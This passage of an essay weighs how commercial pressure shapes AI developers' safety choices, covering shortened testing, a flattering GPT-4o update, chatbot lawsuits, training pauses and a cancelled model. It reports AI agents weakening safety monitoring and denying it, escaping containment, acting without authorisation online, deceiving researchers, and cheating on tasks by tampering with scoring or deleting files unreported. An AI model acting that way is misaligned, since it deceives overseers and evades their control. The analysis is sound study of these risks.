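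So the objection is much stronger against letting a developer decide alone than against releasing models early. A public authority could also approve an early release after weighing the benefits, but the people at risk would at least have some say through their government.

### When a company judges its own product

A developer decides how long to test its model, loses money while it tests, and can keep most of the results to itself. Critics conclude that it will shorten the tests when competition gets tougher.

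The best public evidence that commercial pressure shortens safety testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. People who had tested OpenAI's models said the company now gave its staff and outside testers only days for safety evaluations, compared with months in the past. GPT-4's testers had six months, while some testers of o3, which was due for release that month, had less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The report linked the change to competitive pressure to release models quickly.

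OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This is reasonable for some tests, since a program can try ten thousand known tricks on a model overnight, but it is a poor substitute for an expert who spends weeks working out a new one. The EU's code of practice later suggested 20 business days for most such evaluations, several times what the o3 testers had.

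The Washington Post reported in 2024 that, in an earlier case, OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week before the model's launch that May, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. If the report is right, OpenAI set the date first and made the tests fit it. This is close to direct evidence of commercial pressure, though both reports rely heavily on unnamed people, and nobody has traced a particular accident to the shortened testing.

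Companies can reply that real use reveals faults that tests miss, which is a stronger argument than efficiency. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its maker validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. More of the same internal tests would probably not have revealed these problems.

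A gradual release can catch rare faults before they reach most customers. Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who hold 5,000 conversations have a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. If the company then releases the model to 1% of its customers, and they hold 100,000 conversations, the fault will appear about ten times. In a full release with ten million conversations, it would appear about 1,000 times. The gradual release therefore spares about 990 people, provided that the company notices the first ten cases and acts on them.

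Ten wrong refunds are acceptable, but even one working recipe for a pathogen is too many. The sepsis tool is also an awkward example for companies, because it shows how badly a company can misjudge its own product, and patients bore the risk until others discovered the mistake.

In 2026, much of the trouble came before models were released. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It then described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. A staged release to customers cannot protect people from harm a model causes while the developer is still training, testing or using it internally.

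The two sides could agree on a partial remedy in which an outside evaluator decides when testing is sufficient for a limited release, and the developer then expands access as evidence from real use comes in. That would keep the advantage of gradual release without letting the company's launch date determine how long testing lasts.

### Products that please people too much

A third objection is that companies can harm users by giving them more of what they like. Companies measure how often people return to a product and how highly they rate it, then adjust the product to raise those numbers, but people do not always like what is good for them.

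OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how training on user approval can make a model flatter people. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later said this reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model agreed with people too readily and could encourage their anger, doubts or impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well. It released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Gradual release failed here because the company was measuring user approval, which was the source of the problem.

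This comes close to one of the stronger kinds of evidence, since managers gave users' ratings more weight than the testers' doubts. But high ratings are not the same as profit, and a company that wanted only to make its model more helpful might also train it on thumbs-up data.

The market's reaction was mixed. Users complained loudly, some left because the model flattered them, and OpenAI reacted within days, as defenders of the market would predict. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 four months later, many people protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and some were willing to pay for a model that was pleasant to talk to. The company restored the old model for paying customers.

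Character.AI runs a service on which people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company after he died by suicide. She alleged that it had designed its chatbots in a way that made him dependent on them. Other families also sued. The company expressed its sympathy, added safety features and, in late 2025, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026, so no court decided whether the product caused the deaths.

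The evidence of motive is suggestive. The founders left Google after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there, and one of them said in an interview that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. This shows that they wanted to move faster than a more cautious company would, but not that they knew of a danger to children and ignored it for money.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval, although investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. The bankruptcy is uncertain evidence that bad products fail, because it came two years after the first of these lawsuits, and their effect is hard to separate from the loss of young users and ordinary competition. Google had also reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to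 license the technology and rehire the founders, so the people who made the early decisions did very well financially even though the company later failed.

Unlike a business with a bad refund agent, a lonely teenager who feels attached to a chatbot may be unable to see that the product is bad or switch to another.

### Pauses and a cancelled model

The record also contains expensive delays. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that Astra might be at the Critical level, a conclusion the company had reached only the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration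 about the delay.

The two-week training pause that OpenAI disclosed later that month came at a bad time for its business. In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) wrote that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Revenue had risen from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic, its main rival, had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, so OpenAI was falling behind and had an obvious commercial reason to hurry.

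The direct costs were modest. OpenAI kept selling its products during the pause, so it kept taking in roughly $1 billion every two weeks. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face incident at between $4 million and $15 million, or at most about 0.2% of a quarter's revenue. Delay was the more serious consequence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones.

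The extra monitoring will cost more over time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers. If so, OpenAI is paying for a safeguard that lowers its margins.

Some people online suspected that OpenAI's pause was a marketing trick or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and 刘 points out that outsiders could not easily tell whether they were right. But the break-in at Hugging Face was real, and a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to announce a delay caused by poor security. The more convincing criticism is that OpenAI paused only after the break-in. This shows that a company can learn from an accident, but a pause that prevented one would be more reassuring.

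Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning about two weeks later, after agents in its test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The company had previously said that it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in September after another model escaped from a restricted environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

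OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of restraint, because it stopped a product before customers had it. The company had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters quoted OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

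Cancelling the model was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. Gangwar notes that people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which is what businesses want from an agent. But OpenAI still had plenty of new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation may have delayed an upgrade by only a month or so.

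The company also had some commercial reason to cancel the launch, because customers do not want an agent that lies to them and opens apps without permission. The case shows that a bad test result can stop a planned launch, at least when the fault would annoy paying customers. The decision would be harder if a model served every customer perfectly but also slightly helped terrorists.

### What employees fear

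Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared executives would put profit above safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Some thought the technical problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

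OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The employees' fears about a future decision are not evidence about past ones. The sources are also anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a journalist. But the sources have seen models that outsiders have not, and many employees own shares that could lose value if the companies stopped releasing products. A warning deserves more weight when it could cost the speaker money. These warnings would deserve much more if the employees could point to a specific recommendation that executives had rejected.

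The employees also disagree about what to do with the strongest models. One suggestion is to keep them inside the companies and sell only products built with their help, for example in science or mathematics. This could protect the public by denying criminals direct access to the models. But Anthropic objects that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and the break-in at Hugging Face supports this objection, because the models responsible included one that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Internal use also does not remove the profit motive, because a company can earn a great deal from a model that writes its software and speeds up its research.

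### The same pressure and very different models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results that make it unlikely that commercial pressure alone explains how AI models behave. If it did, companies under similar pressure would produce similar models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios.

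Cheating here means taking a shortcut, such as tampering with the scoring, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
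|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These two companies were competing hard with each other for customers and investors, but they still built agents that rarely cheat. Google's two models have the same owner and shareholders, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other.

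OpenAI's models also differ from one another. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. OpenAI reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. The company attributes the difference to several changes in how it trained Astra, including more careful grading. Technical choices therefore matter a great deal, even inside one company under the same commercial pressure.

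Commercial pressure may even have helped, because businesses will pay for an agent that does not delete their files. It might also explain some of the bad results. Google sells its Flash models as a faster, cheaper line, and a company may spend less on making a cheap product behave well, but Gray Swan's figures cannot show whether that happened here.

A low cheating rate is weak evidence that a model is safe for outsiders, though. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks through a model's safeguards. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 95% chance against the second. Customers have little reason to demand lower rates, so the economics of underinvestment would predict too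 little spending on these safeguards.

### Preparing for models that somebody will release anyway

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available and society to change at the pace of people and organisations rather than the pace of the technology. They see making models behave well as only one defence among many. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part of the defence and want it to become central. They also want existing institutions to reform, not just resist change. The three are founding a nonprofit to work on these questions.

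Suppose criminals use AI in 100 successful attacks on hospitals a year, each of which does $10 million of damage, for a total of $1 billion. They use one developer's model in 40 of the attacks. If that developer withdraws the model and half of those attacks still happen with another model, the total damage falls to $800 million. If the hospitals instead install backups that halve the damage from every attack, it falls to $500 million, whichever models the criminals use.

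The backups also protect against a careless competitor and a model that anyone can download. They make a developer's restraint more useful too, because a six-month pause does more good if hospitals use the time to prepare.

If hospitals and taxpayers pay for resilience measures, the developer keeps its revenue while the people at risk fund their own protection, which strengthens the moral objection. A charge on developers could correct this. Resilience also works best against harm that people can survive and repair. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, but it can't bring back people who die in an epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions deserve more attention, but somebody still needs to be able to stop a release that poses the worst risks.

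### The cases compared

The table applies the same test to harmful decisions and to restraint.

| Decision | Evidence of commercial motive | Harm | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives some testers of o3 less than a week (2025) | Fairly strong: testers describe a rush to release, while OpenAI says its tests became more efficient | None publicly traced to the shorter tests | Stricter requirements in 2026, after other incidents |
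| OpenAI releases a flattering update to GPT-4o (April 2025) | Moderate: users' ratings outweighed testers' doubts | Encouragement of impulsive or unwise behaviour, on an unknown scale | OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days |
| Character.AI offers chatbot companions to minors (until late 2025) | Moderate: the founders wanted to launch quickly, and families alleged that the design fostered dependence | Families blamed it for deaths, but no court decided the cause | Limits on under-18s, settlements, then bankruptcy in 2026 |
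| OpenAI runs an agent that enters a Medicare portal (June 2026) | None public | Minor direct effects, according to Australia's prime minister | The government learned of it in September |
| OpenAI tests hacking abilities without monitoring a model that escapes (July 2026) | Alleged by California but unproven | A break-in at Hugging Face | A training pause, stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
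| OpenAI pauses some training (August 2026) | Points the other way: investors wanted faster growth | Delays to research and later models | The largest run restarted on 28 August under stricter rules |
| Anthropic pauses some training (announced around 1 September 2026) | None public | Delays of unknown cost | The pause was itself a response to unauthorised actions by its agents |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Mixed: it gave up a planned product, but the faults would also have put off customers | Customers waited longer for an upgrade | A successor in November |
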